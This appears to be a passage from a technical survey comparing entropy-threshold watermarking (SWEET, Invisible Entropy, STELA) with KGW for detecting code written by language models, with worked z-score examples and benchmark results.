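To keep the false positive rate below 5%, a detector that counts all the tokens needs at least 37 green ones out of 60, and marked programs of this kind would have that many a little over a third of the time. A detector that counts only the free tokens needs at least 12 green ones out of 15, which marked programs would have about 82% of the time.

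The reduction in required length is even larger. At these green rates, a program needs about 520 tokens to reach an expected z-score of 4 if the detector counts every token, and about 130 if it counts only the free ones.

SWEET can't make up for a shortage of free tokens, however. Even if all 15 free tokens were green, the z-score would be only 7.5 / 1.94 ≈ 3.87, just short of 4. This shortfall is partly due to the normal approximation. The exact chance of 15 green tokens out of 15 is 1 in 32,768, or about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly below the nominal false positive rate for a threshold of 4. An exact binomial test would therefore accept this program as marked, but only if none of the 15 tokens were red.

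A smaller green list raises the maximum possible z-score. With γ = 0.25, 11 green tokens out of 15 are enough for a z-score above 4. But the approximation now understates the false positive rate, which is actually about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the stated rate. The exact test is even more important for SWEET than for KGW, because SWEET leaves so few tokens to count.

An operator could apply the entropy threshold only during generation or only during detection. If the model skipped low-entropy tokens and the detector counted every token, programs would be protected and the detector wouldn't need the model, but the score in the example would stay at 1.36. If the model marked every token and the detector counted only high-entropy ones, the score would rise to 2.71, but the watermark would still break programs.

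Gu and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the next token's entropy is above the threshold, and compared using entropy only for detection with using the classifier for both writing and detection. Using the classifier for both gave a higher pass@1 at every bias strength they tried, as one would expect. It also gave a higher AUROC, which is harder to explain, because tokens that the detector ignores shouldn't affect the score whether or not the model marked them. Perhaps marking them changes the rest of the program.

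### Does choosing tokens cause false alarms?

SWEET leaves out most of a text before testing it, but this doesn't bias the test toward finding a watermark. It chooses tokens by their entropy, which depends on the model and the text but not on the secret key. A detector that left out red tokens, by contrast, would find a watermark in every text.

The detector could mark the high-entropy positions in a human-written program before a random key decides the colours, so each marked token is still green with probability γ. If there are T_h marked tokens and none of the sequences repeats, the number of green ones follows the usual binomial distribution with T_h in place of T. Gu and colleagues make the same argument with the normal approximation. The z-score of human text has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whatever share of the tokens the detector counts, so the choice of τ doesn't change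 the false positive rate.

The argument still holds if the detector estimates the entropy badly, for instance because it has the wrong prompt or uses a smaller model. The detector would select the wrong tokens, but its selection still wouldn't depend on the key. With bad estimates, the detector therefore misses some marked programs but doesn't raise more false alarms.

The operator has to fix τ before looking at the colours. A detector that tried four thresholds on the same program and kept the highest z-score would have up to four times the intended false positive rate. The operator can tune τ by trying several thresholds on a separate set of programs, but a detector that tries several on the program it is judging needs the same kind of correction as one that tries several keys.

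The threshold may also reduce the clusters of false alarms that arise when a fixed key happens to make common boilerplate green. Much of the boilerplate in Python files is imports and loop headers, and SWEET skips most of these because they have low entropy.

### A theorem about lower bounds

Lee and colleagues support the threshold with a theorem. It builds on KGW's lower bound on the number of green tokens, which uses spike entropy, the measure that responds to how far one or a few tokens dominate. Let

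c = e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ),

and let S be the average spike entropy of the whole text. KGW's bound says that the expected share of green tokens is at least γcS. Putting this into the formula for the z-score gives an expected score of at least

γ√T (cS − 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)).

A completely certain token adds nothing to this bound, because its spike entropy is 1/c.

Now let S_h be the average spike entropy of the T_h tokens above the threshold. The same steps give a lower bound for SWEET, with T_h in place of T and S_h in place of S. Removing the tokens with the lowest spike entropy raises the average, so S_h is at least as large as S, but T_h is smaller than T. SWEET's bound is at least as high as KGW's if

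√(T_h / T) ≥ (cS − 1) / (cS_h − 1).

Theorem 1 states this as a limit on the share of tokens that the detector may ignore:

ignored share ≤ 1 − ((cS − 1) / (cS_h − 1))².

The 60-token program easily meets the condition. If the bound uses the free tokens' green rate of 85%, cS_h − 1 is 0.7. The forced tokens contribute zero, so cS − 1 is a quarter of that, or 0.175. The limit on ignored tokens is then 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%, and SWEET ignores only 75%. The condition always holds when the ignored tokens are completely forced, so it can fail only if they carry some signal.

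The theorem shows only that a lower bound on the expected z-score rises, and the expected z-score itself can still fall. Suppose a text has 20 positions where two tokens are equally likely and 20 where the whole vocabulary is equally likely, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A threshold of 1 nat ignores the two-way choices, which make up 50% of the text, within the 54% the theorem allows. The lower bound rises from 3.28 to 3.41, but the true expected z-score falls from 3.61 to 3.41. KGW's bound on the green rate is exact when all tokens are equally likely, but for two-way choices it is 64%, while the true rate is 69%. The bound therefore underestimates how much evidence the detector loses by ignoring two-way choices.

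The theorem also assumes a threshold on spike entropy, while SWEET uses Shannon entropy. Gu and colleagues also prefer Shannon entropy, because its values are more spread out, which makes it easier to set a threshold. But a long list of unlikely alternatives can push a position with a clear favourite over a Shannon threshold. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.79 nats. With τ = 0.7, SWEET would count this position and ignore an even choice between two tokens, which carries more signal. SWEET would also bias the position. If the favourite were red, its probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.68, which is the kind of damage the threshold is meant to prevent.

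The theorem makes it plausible that a threshold helps, but only experiments can show whether it does on real programs. Yu and colleagues found that SWEET beat plain KGW on newer code models in most tests with sampling, but not with beam search.

### How high should the threshold be?

A higher threshold τ is always safer for the program, because the model writes more of the tokens without bias. In the experiments, pass@1 rose from KGW's level towards the unmarked model's as τ increased, but detection improved at first and then got worse.

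A made-up program of 60 tokens shows why. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the chance of a green token is 0.50 at the 36 positions where the token is forced, 0.69 at the 8 with two equally likely tokens, 0.81 at the 8 with four, and 0.88 at the 8 where the whole vocabulary is equally likely.

| Threshold (nats) | Tokens counted | Surplus of green tokens | Expected z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 7.0 | 1.82 |
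| 0.5 | 24 | 7.0 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 16 | 5.5 | 2.76 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.0 | 2.15 |

The first step removes only noise. Each later step also removes part of the signal, and the loss soon outweighs the reduction in noise.

The detector should drop a token if the token's surplus is less than half the average surplus per token. The z-score is proportional to the total surplus divided by the square root of the number of tokens, and removing one token out of n reduces that square root by a fraction of about 1/(2n). The score therefore improves if the token contributes a smaller fraction than that to the total surplus. In the table, the 24 tokens above 0.5 nats have an average surplus of 0.29. A choice between two tokens has a surplus of 0.19, which is more than half of 0.29, so the detector should keep it.

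The same pattern appears in real output. For the problem where `mean` replaced `sum`, Lee and colleagues compared KGW with SWEET at three thresholds. All three thresholds improved the code and the z-score over KGW, and the middle threshold gave the highest z-score. Across their three main Python benchmarks, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, detection was best at thresholds of roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

To find a good threshold without generating and testing thousands of programs, they calibrate it on existing code. For a text of fixed length, the z-score is proportional to

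√(T_h / T) × (G_h / T_h − γ),

the square root of the share of tokens counted, times the amount by which their green rate exceeds γ. The square root is essential here. Without it, the formula would give the total surplus per token of text, which can only fall as τ rises, and the best threshold would always be zero.

The calibration estimates both parts of this formula from a collection of human-written code:

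1. The model reads the code and produces logits for every position.
2. For each position, the program computes the entropy.
3. It also splits the vocabulary at random 500 times, adds δ to the green logits each time, and averages the chance of a green token.
4. For each candidate τ, it finds the share of positions above τ and their average chance of a green token, and puts both into the formula.

Lee and colleagues did this for StarCoder with the Python part of CodeSearchNet, a large public collection of code. The score was highest for thresholds between 0.82 and 0.87 nats, near the top of the range that worked best in the experiments. The method takes little compute because the model has to process the collection only once. An earlier version of their paper used a rougher method, trying only the median, mean and third quartile of the entropy in human-written code as thresholds.

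A threshold of 0.82 to 0.87 nats corresponds to about 2.3 or 2.4 equally likely tokens, so it protects every position with only two possible tokens, even if they are equally likely. It would protect a choice between only `sum` and `mean`, but not if several other tokens were also plausible.

This optimum is higher than the best threshold in the made-up program, perhaps partly because of the size of the green list. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, a choice between two equally likely tokens is green 42% of the time, a surplus of 0.17, while a completely free position has a surplus of 0.62. The two-way choice now contributes little more than a quarter as much as the free position, rather than half, so dropping it is more likely to help.

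The calibration is based only on detection. An operator who cares more about working programs can choose a higher threshold and accept a somewhat weaker signal. Lee and colleagues used 1.2 for their main comparison with KGW, although their calibration yields a lower value.

Thresholds don't carry over from one model to another. For an instruction-tuned version of StarCoder, whose next-token predictions had much lower entropy, Lee and colleagues searched thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2 and tried values of δ as high as 20. A threshold of 0.85 nats would presumably have left very few tokens to mark. But a threshold of 0.1 offers much less protection. When one token has a probability of 0.97 and a single alternative has the rest, the entropy is about 0.13, so the full bias would still apply.

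A threshold is also ambiguous unless the operator specifies how to compute the entropy. The published algorithms compute it from the model's original logits, before applying any temperature. The four words that might follow "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.2 nats at a temperature of 1 but only 0.5 at 0.2. With τ = 0.85, SWEET would mark this position under the published rule but skip it if the entropy were computed after applying a temperature of 0.2. If the model's operator and the detector use different conventions, the detector will count the wrong tokens.

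Even a well-calibrated threshold relies on tokens with many alternatives being safe to change. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (2026) challenges this for code, because keywords, which control what a program does, often have the highest entropy.

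## How large is the gain on code in experiments?

Lee and colleagues tested SWEET mainly on StarCoder with three sets of Python problems: the 164 in HumanEval, 500 short exercises from MBPP, and 1,000 data science problems from DS-1000. StarCoder generated 20 or 40 programs for each problem at a temperature of 0.2. They then tested how well the detector could distinguish these programs from the human-written solutions in the benchmarks.

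A stronger watermark is easier to detect but breaks more programs, so results for a single setting can mislead. Lee and colleagues therefore tested KGW at 15 settings, combining each of three values of γ (0.1, 0.25 and 0.5) with each of five values of δ (from 0.5 to 4). They tested SWEET at 60 settings, combining each of those 15 with four entropy thresholds (0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 nats). The table shows the settings with the highest pass@1 among those with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

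| Benchmark | Unmarked pass@1 | KGW pass@1 | SWEET pass@1 | KGW AUROC | SWEET AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 24.2% | 33.2% | 0.930 | 0.906 |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% | 0.944 | 0.924 |

KGW reduced the number of working programs StarCoder generated by 24% on HumanEval, 36% on MBPP and 67% on DS-1000, while SWEET reduced it by 2%, 12% and 29%. StarCoder generated 6,560 HumanEval programs per method, so the standard error of a difference in pass@1 is at most about 0.8 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain SWEET's 0.8-point loss on HumanEval, but not KGW's 8.1-point loss.

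The table probably makes KGW look worse than it is on MBPP and DS-1000. Its AUROC there is well above the required 0.9, because the larger values of δ tested were one unit apart and the next weaker setting presumably fell below it. A value in between would have brought the AUROC closer to 0.9 and broken fewer programs.

Comparing the methods at a similar pass@1 avoids most of this problem. Lee and colleagues also picked the settings with the best detection among those that lowered pass@1 by about 10% relative to unmarked code. The last two columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate below 5%.

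| Benchmark | KGW pass@1 | SWEET pass@1 | KGW AUROC | SWEET AUROC | KGW detected | SWEET detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 29.6% | 32.6% | 0.822 | 0.943 | 40.2% | 83.5% |
| MBPP | 34.5% | 33.8% | 0.718 | 0.873 | 17.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 23.9% | 23.7% | 0.627 | 0.815 | 15.2% | 38.4% |

The two methods produced nearly the same share of working programs on MBPP and DS-1000, but the detector caught more programs with SWEET than with the other method: 3.3 times as many on MBPP and 2.5 times as many on DS-1000. This is the best evidence in the paper that the entropy threshold helps.

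SWEET probably didn't win only because it had four times as many settings to choose from. With the threshold fixed at 1.2, or at any of the other three values, each method has 15 settings, and SWEET's best tradeoffs between pass@1 and AUROC were still ahead on all three benchmarks. But Lee and colleagues chose the settings on the same problems they used to report the results, so the figures for both methods are somewhat inflated.

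### Other languages, longer programs and another model

SWEET also outperformed KGW on C++ and Java versions of the HumanEval problems. In C++, pass@1 was 29.4% for the unmarked model, 29.0% for SWEET and 25.9% for KGW. AUROC was 0.904 for SWEET and 0.887 for KGW, although the paper lists the KGW result among those of at least 0.9. In Java, pass@1 was 31.5% for the unmarked model, 22.6% for SWEET and 9.5% for KGW, and AUROC was 0.969 for SWEET and 0.947 for KGW. StarCoder generated only five programs per problem in these languages, so the results are less precise than those for Python.

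Lee and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned version of StarCoder on ClassEval, a set of 100 tasks that each require a whole Python class. They generated five programs per task and reported pass@5, the share of tasks with at least one working program. The unmarked model solved 14 tasks, SWEET 13 and KGW 12, so these results can't show which method preserves code better. SWEET was still easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.939 for KGW. KGW's AUROC is also high, probably because whole classes are much longer than single functions.

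The general-purpose model LLaMA2-13B solved 17.3% of HumanEval problems (pass@1) without a watermark. The two watermarks lowered this to almost the same rate, 15.4% with KGW and 15.5% with SWEET, but the detector identified 40% of the KGW programs and 62% of the SWEET programs.

### Detectors that don't use a watermark

Lee and colleagues also tested several detectors that look for existing differences between human and machine code. These included GPTZero, a commercial classifier, and DetectGPT, which checks how a text's probability changes when another model rewrites parts of it. On the three main Python benchmarks, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

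One likely reason is that StarCoder's HumanEval programs were short, averaging only 59 tokens. DetectGPT was also limited by its second model, whose rewrites of a line of code were usually either identical to the original or broken. Comparing them with the original therefore provided very little information.

These detectors did better on longer code. On ClassEval, GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.885 and caught 80% of the generated programs, compared with 84% for KGW. A watermark therefore seems most useful for short functions, where these detectors fail, although short functions are also the hardest to watermark.

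### How strict is the test?

All these detection rates are for a false positive rate of up to 5%, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 1.64. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 4 for prose. On HumanEval, the 5% limit means that a detector can wrongly flag up to eight of the 164 human-written solutions.

By a rough calculation, SWEET would miss most marked programs on HumanEval if the detection threshold rose from a z-score of 1.64 to 4. It detects 83.5% of them at the lower threshold. If their z-scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that rate implies an average score of about 2.6, and only 8% would exceed 4. With a standard deviation of 2, about 42% would.

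The result also depends on code length. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 3, SWEET's AUROC on HumanEval and MBPP reached 1.0 for code longer than 70 tokens, while KGW's did not. However, the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of these comparisons may have used as few as 20 programs of each kind.

KGW sometimes had the higher true positive rate. In the comparison at an AUROC of at least 0.9, it detected 72% of programs on MBPP and 79% on DS-1000, compared with 55% and 65% for SWEET. In these settings, KGW's watermark was stronger than necessary and broke many more programs. In Java, KGW also detected more programs in the comparison meant to allow a 10% loss, 52% against 46%. But that comparison was uneven, because the actual losses were 19% for KGW and 12% for SWEET.

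### Renaming variables

A programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does. Lee and colleagues tested how this affects detection by replacing variable names in 273 MBPP programs with random strings of two to five characters. Detection got worse as they renamed more variables. When they renamed all of them, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8, though it stayed above KGW's.

Renaming damages the watermark so much because a model has the most freedom when it chooses names. As the entropy threshold rose, the share of marked tokens that belonged to names grew from 26% to 63%. A higher threshold is less likely to break the program but makes the watermark depend more on names, which are easy to change. Renaming also changes the green list for the token after each name.

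### Newer models

Later papers mostly include SWEET as a baseline for another watermark. Researchers in this position have less reason to tune SWEET carefully than its inventors did, but they test it on newer models. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to embed a watermark and compared it with KGW and SWEET. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct. KGW and SWEET both used γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a temperature of 0.2.

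| Benchmark | Unmarked pass@1 | KGW pass@1 | SWEET pass@1 | KGW AUROC | SWEET AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 55.2% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| HumanEval+ | 48.8% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 0.799 | 0.765 |
| MBPP | 52.5% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| MBPP+ | 65.3% | 31.9% | 42.8% | 0.825 | 0.841 |

SWEET again kept more programs working than KGW, by 10 to 11 percentage points. But it still lost 23 to 34% of the unmarked model's pass@1, and recovered only a third to a half of what KGW lost. On HumanEval, SWEET's loss was smaller with ten attempts per problem, at 16% for pass@10 compared with 24% for pass@1.

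Neither method is clearly better on detection. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but stricter tests, which shouldn't affect how easy a watermark is to detect. Yet SWEET's AUROC was 0.033 lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval, and KGW's was 0.028 higher. The gaps between the two methods in the table are about this size or smaller, so they could be noise. At the same δ, more of this model's programs passed their tests with the threshold, without a clear change in detection.

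Javidnia and colleagues also asked two other language models to rewrite the watermarked programs without changing what they do. On MBPP, SWEET's AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.787 with the first model and 0.747 with the second. KGW's fell from 0.890 to 0.738 and 0.765, so SWEET kept its lead with the first model but not with the second.

In *PromptMark*, Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026) ran SWEET on a Qwen model with default settings and got pass rates of 43.8% on MBPP and 27.0% on HumanEval, with AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.810. They conclude that SWEET significantly harms correctness, but they give no results for the same model without a watermark. Their own method had much higher pass rates, but they ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and its final version could retry after failing a test. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm SWEET did.

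Their detection results are more useful because they include a stricter limit on false positives. On MBPP, the detector caught 72% of the programs watermarked with SWEET at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 44% at 1%. On HumanEval, the share caught fell from 54% to 45%.

*RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared SWEET with three methods that edit a finished program in ways meant to preserve its function. Nearly all the edited programs still worked. SWEET's pass rate was lower, especially on APPS, a set of harder programming challenges.

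Part of this gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues counted only problems that the unmarked program had solved. The editing methods start from that working program, but SWEET generates a new one. If a model solves a hard problem half the time, a second attempt will fail half the time even without a watermark. The pass rate therefore overstates how much SWEET damages code, and the error is probably largest on difficult benchmarks such as APPS.

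### Watermarking existing code

In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, researchers at Meta used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite existing HumanEval and MBPP solutions with watermarks. As they made the watermark stronger, pass@1 fell more steeply for KGW and SWEET than for the other methods. No method achieved both a high pass@1 and a high detection rate.

The study used a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, much stricter than the 5% used in most experiments on SWEET. The method with the best tradeoff changes how the model draws each token and doesn't use green lists. At a temperature of 1, 92% of its rewritten programs worked, but the detector caught only 3% of those. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased detection to 29% but reduced the share of working programs to 71%. Rewriting is a hard test because the model is given a complete solution and must preserve its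 behavior, while a model writing new code may have more freedom.

The researchers counted only watermarked programs that passed their tests, because failing ones often contain repeated text that inflates the detection rate. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B rewrote code at a temperature of 1.4, the detector caught 72% of all its programs but only 29% of the working ones. Lee and colleagues didn't separate working programs from failing ones, and about two thirds of StarCoder's HumanEval programs failed even without a watermark. The detection rates they reported may therefore be too high for the programs people would use.

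The Meta study also tested entropy filtering on its own. Llama-3.2-3B rewrote 100 passages from Dickens with each watermark, and the detector ignored tokens below various entropy thresholds. The researchers looked for a threshold that improved detection by more than 5% on at least half of the passages. For most watermarks, only a minority of settings had such a threshold, and the median improvement in those cases never exceeded 20%.

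This is consistent with the results on code. Prose has fewer forced tokens than code, so ignoring them removes less noise. The detector also had to estimate entropy from the rewritten passage alone, whereas the model had generated that passage with the original in its context. The experiment changed only which tokens the detector counted, so it couldn't measure SWEET's other benefit, less damage to the text.

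### Why do the losses differ so much?

SWEET reduced StarCoder's working programs on HumanEval by 2% but the Qwen model's by 24%. One reason is that Lee and colleagues searched a grid of settings for each benchmark and reported the best tradeoffs, while Javidnia and colleagues used the same γ and δ throughout. Yu and colleagues point out that results at one setting can't show a tradeoff, so they varied the strength of each watermark and compared the resulting curves of pass@1 against F1, which combines the share of watermarked programs detected with the share of flags that are correct.

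The entropy threshold may matter even more. Javidnia and colleagues don't state theirs. If it was as low as those Lee and colleagues tried for the instruction-tuned StarCoder, the bias applied to many tokens where a wrong choice could break the program, which would fit the large loss on Qwen. With a threshold of 1.2, the bias would probably have applied to few tokens, and the loss of a quarter of the working programs would be harder to explain.

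SWEET's loss also depends on the type of problem. Even with StarCoder and tuned settings, it ranged from 2% on HumanEval to 29% on DS-1000. Data science code often requires choosing among several plausible library functions, only one of which gives the right result. That choice can have high entropy, in which case the threshold wouldn't protect it.

The best threshold also varies between benchmarks. *Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) describes a search over the same four thresholds, using a version of SWEET with a modified detector. The best values were 0.9 and 1.2 on HumanEval but 0.3 and 0.6 on MBPP, although both benchmarks consist of short Python functions. An operator can't easily tune the threshold for each request, as a researcher can for each benchmark, because the detector receives only the finished code and has to use the same threshold as the model did.

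## What must the detector have to apply the threshold?

A finished program contains the tokens the model chose but not the probabilities behind those choices, so SWEET's detector has to recompute the entropy at every position to work out which tokens to count. KGW's detector doesn't need the probabilities. To get the same entropy values as the generator, SWEET's detector needs the model that wrote the code and the prompt the model received. Lee and colleagues gave their detector both in their main experiments, and they list the need for the model as a limitation.

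The prompt matters because it narrows down what can come next. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The token `max` is almost certain after `return`, so SWEET leaves it unmarked. A detector that has only the code might give `sum`, `len` and `min` about the same probability as `max`, estimate an entropy above τ, and count the token. Without the prompt, the entropy estimates will usually be too high, probably most of all in the first few lines, where there is little earlier code to show what the user asked for.

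### What a wrong estimate costs

If the entropy estimate is too low, the detector may leave out a token that the model marked, which loses evidence. If it is too high, the detector may count a token that the model did not mark, which adds noise because that token is green only by chance. Neither error raises the false positive rate.

The earlier marked program of 60 tokens has 15 free tokens that are green 85% of the time and 45 forced tokens that are green half of the time. A detector that sorts them perfectly gets an expected z-score of 2.71. Leaving out one free token or counting one forced token lowers the score by about 0.09. The table shows what happens if the detector is equally accurate on free and forced tokens.

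| Tokens sorted correctly | Tokens counted | Expected z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 15 | 2.71 |
| 90% | 18 | 2.23 |
| 80% | 21 | 1.83 |
| 70% | 24 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 27 | 1.21 |

KGW's detector, which counts every token, gets 1.36, so sorting the tokens is only worthwhile if its accuracy is above about 65%. Real errors should do somewhat less harm, because most will involve tokens close to the threshold, and counting or excluding those tokens matters less.

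### Guessing the prompt

Lee and colleagues tested a detector that didn't know the prompt. They put each of five generic openings, such as `def solution(*args):`, in front of the code and averaged the five z-scores. On HumanEval, the AUROC was lower than with the real prompts, but SWEET still had better tradeoffs between pass@1 and AUROC than KGW at every entropy threshold. Averaging takes five runs of the model instead of one. It also makes the scores of unmarked code vary less than ordinary z-scores, so the usual cutoffs flag less unmarked code than they would with a single z-score.

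*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* reports a similar test on MBPP that used a single generic prompt, and the loss was much larger. StarCoder generated the programs with KGW's watermark at every position, and only the detectors differed. The table gives F1 scores, which reflect both misses and false alarms.

| Detector | Prompt | F1 at 5% false positives | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
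| KGW | Not needed | 0.498 | 0.741 |
| SWEET | Real | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| SWEET | Generic | 0.580 | 0.762 |

If half of the programs are marked, a detector that flags every program gets an F1 of 0.667, so the best scores without the real prompt are not far above the minimum. SWEET's lead over KGW in best F1 shrank from about 0.12 with the real prompt to 0.02 with the generic one. At a 5% false positive rate, the F1 scores imply that SWEET's detector caught about 65% of the marked programs with the real prompt and 43% with the generic one, while KGW's caught about 35%. The paper's own detector, EWD, which weights tokens by entropy instead of using a cutoff, scored 0.764 with the generic prompt, barely higher than SWEET's.

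The loss could be even larger for code that the model wrote with SWEET, because tokens that the detector wrongly counted would not have received the bias and would carry no evidence. In this test, those tokens had received the bias, so they might carry a little evidence.

### Smaller models and running time

Running the model on finished text is much faster than generating text with it, because the model can process all the tokens in one pass instead of one pass per token. For texts of 200 tokens, the same paper reports an average of 9.5 seconds for generation, 0.039 seconds for KGW's detector and 0.083 seconds for SWEET's. At those rates, a single graphics card would need about 11,000 hours to check a billion texts with KGW and 23,000 with SWEET.

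Needing the model is probably a bigger obstacle than the doubled time. StarCoder has 15.5 billion parameters, which take up 31 gigabytes at two bytes each, and larger models need more. The companies behind the leading commercial models also keep the parameters secret.

The detector can use a smaller model than the one that wrote the code. When Lee and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to check code written by LLaMA2-13B, detection was only slightly worse than with the original model and still better than KGW's. They suggest this worked because the two models were trained on the same text, so an unrelated model might do worse.

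Gu and colleagues used smaller versions of StarCoder to estimate token entropy in HumanEval programs that the full model had written with KGW's watermark. KGW's detector, which doesn't filter tokens, had an AUROC of 0.904 and caught 65% of the programs at a false positive rate below 5%. Ignoring tokens with low entropy under the 3-billion-parameter version raised these figures to 0.933 and 72%. With the 1-billion-parameter version, the AUROC was 0.925, but the detector caught only 62% of the programs, fewer than without filtering. The full-size model reached 0.944 and 79%, but on programs marked with SWEET, so both the model and the watermark differ in that comparison.

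### Invisible Entropy: predicting entropy with a small network

Gu and colleagues wanted a detector that doesn't need the large model or a stand-in from the same family. SWEET only has to know whether the entropy is above τ, and their method, Invisible Entropy, trains a small network to predict this from the preceding text:

1. The program turns the tokens so far back into plain text and splits the text again for SimCSE, a small model that represents text as a list of numbers. This makes the method compatible with any language model's tokenizer.
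2. SimCSE reads the most recent part of the text, up to its length limit, and produces a summary.
3. A small classifier, the entropy tagger, uses the summary to estimate the probability that the next token has low entropy.
4. If the tagger predicts high entropy, the program applies KGW's bias. Otherwise it leaves the logits alone.

The detector repeats the first three steps and counts only the tokens that the tagger puts in the high group. Together, SimCSE and the tagger have 130 million parameters, less than 1% of StarCoder's.

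To train the tagger, Gu and colleagues cut 374 MBPP problems and their solutions into 29,747 partial texts and used StarCoder to compute the true entropy after each. With thresholds from 0.3 to 1.5 nats, the tagger was right 81 to 87% of the time on the MBPP test problems, but only 67 to 76% on HumanEval, which it hadn't trained on. Even the higher figures are hard to judge, because if 80% of the tokens are below the threshold, a tagger that labels every token low-entropy is right 80% of the time.

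The generator and the detector both use the tagger, so they select the same tokens even when it is wrong. If only the detector used it, an accuracy of 70% would lose most of SWEET's advantage. The tagger's errors harm the program instead, because the model biases some forced tokens and leaves some free ones unmarked. The generator and the detector must also give the tagger the same text, which in the published algorithms includes the prompt.

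The method also searches for a separate threshold for each program. It starts at 1.5 nats and goes down in steps of 0.3. At each step it records the share of tokens that the watermark covers and the number of green tokens. It stops when a lower threshold covers a larger share but gives fewer green tokens, and keeps the previous threshold. In one example, the watermark covered 12% of tokens at 0.9, with 7 green. At 0.6 it covered 49%, with 63 green, and at 0.3 it covered 57%, with 26 green, so the search chose 0.6.

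With a single fixed program and exact entropies, the number of green tokens can't fall as the threshold is lowered, because lowering it only adds tokens to the count. The number can fall if the model writes a new program at each threshold, and in another published example the programs do differ. The program the search chose has a comment before nearly every statement, while the other three have none. Comments contain many tokens that the model can choose freely, but anyone can delete the comments.

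A detector that has only the finished program can't repeat the search for the threshold, and the paper's detection algorithm requires the threshold as an input. A detector that searched for its own threshold by counting green tokens would need the usual correction for trying several thresholds.

The table shows the main results with StarCoder. The last column of each group shows the share of watermarked programs detected at a false positive rate below 5%.

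| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | AUROC | Caught | MBPP pass@1 | AUROC | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | – | 37.8% | – | – |
| KGW | 25.3% | 0.904 | 65% | 24.2% | 0.930 | 72% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 0.944 | 79% | 32.2% | 0.901 | 54% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 0.941 | 79% | 30.1% | 0.892 | 53% |

Invisible Entropy nearly matched SWEET with a far smaller detector. However, the comparison slightly favours Invisible Entropy, because Gu and colleagues reported its best setting among those that lowered pass@1 by no more than 20%, while SWEET's figures are averages over several thresholds.

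Invisible Entropy was only slightly faster than SWEET. Checking the HumanEval programs took 100 seconds with Invisible Entropy, 111 with SWEET and 56 with KGW, so the paper's statement that Invisible Entropy had the lowest runtime is wrong. One likely reason the saving was small is that SimCSE has to process the text again for each new token, whereas StarCoder processes the whole program in one pass. The main advantages of Invisible Entropy are that it uses less memory and doesn't require sharing the large model.

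### Using grammar instead of entropy

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability*, remove the neural estimate of entropy altogether. Their scheme, STELA, measures how predictable the grammar is. They label the words in a large collection of human writing by part of speech, such as noun or verb, and record which labels follow which. For a context c, made up of the labels of the preceding words, they compute

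λ(c) = H(next label | c) / ln K,

where K is the number of different labels that ever follow c. The result is near 0 when grammar dictates the next kind of word and near 1 when many kinds are about equally likely. For English, the context is just the label of the previous word, while for Chinese and Korean it is the last three labels.

The values go into a lookup table. During writing, the program multiplies δ by λ, so the bias is weak where the grammar is rigid. The detector labels the finished text, looks up the same values and uses them as weights:

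z = Σ λₜ(gₜ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ λₜ²)

Here gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The detector needs the key, the tokenizer, the table and a program that labels parts of speech, but not the model or the prompt. As with SWEET's choice of tokens, the weights don't bias the test. Labelling errors can still weaken detection. A word's label may also change between writing and detection, because the generator has only the words written so far, while the detector has the whole text.

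Park and colleagues tested STELA on prose from three small models, with 500 texts per language. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 94 to 99% of the English texts. These rates were within two percentage points of KGW's, and the differences could be chance. In Korean, it detected 95 to 96%, compared with 90 to 95% for KGW. Text quality was about the same. When GPT-5.1 compared pairs of English texts, it chose STELA's 521 times and KGW's 475 times.

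The STELA paper doesn't test code, and its method may not transfer well. λ measures uncertainty about the kind of word that comes next, not the word itself. Across English texts, average λ and average token entropy had a correlation of only 0.35, so one explains about 12% of the variation in the other. After `def`, Python's grammar allows only a name, so the next category is certain, but the model can choose almost any name. Applying STELA directly to Python would leave such positions unmarked, although they are among the safest to change.

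### Who could run each detector?

| Detector | Needed to select or weight tokens | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | Nothing | Not needed |
| SWEET | The original model or a similar one | Needed for accurate entropy |
| Invisible Entropy | A 130-million-parameter network | Part of the published method |
| STELA | A part-of-speech labeller and a table | Not needed |

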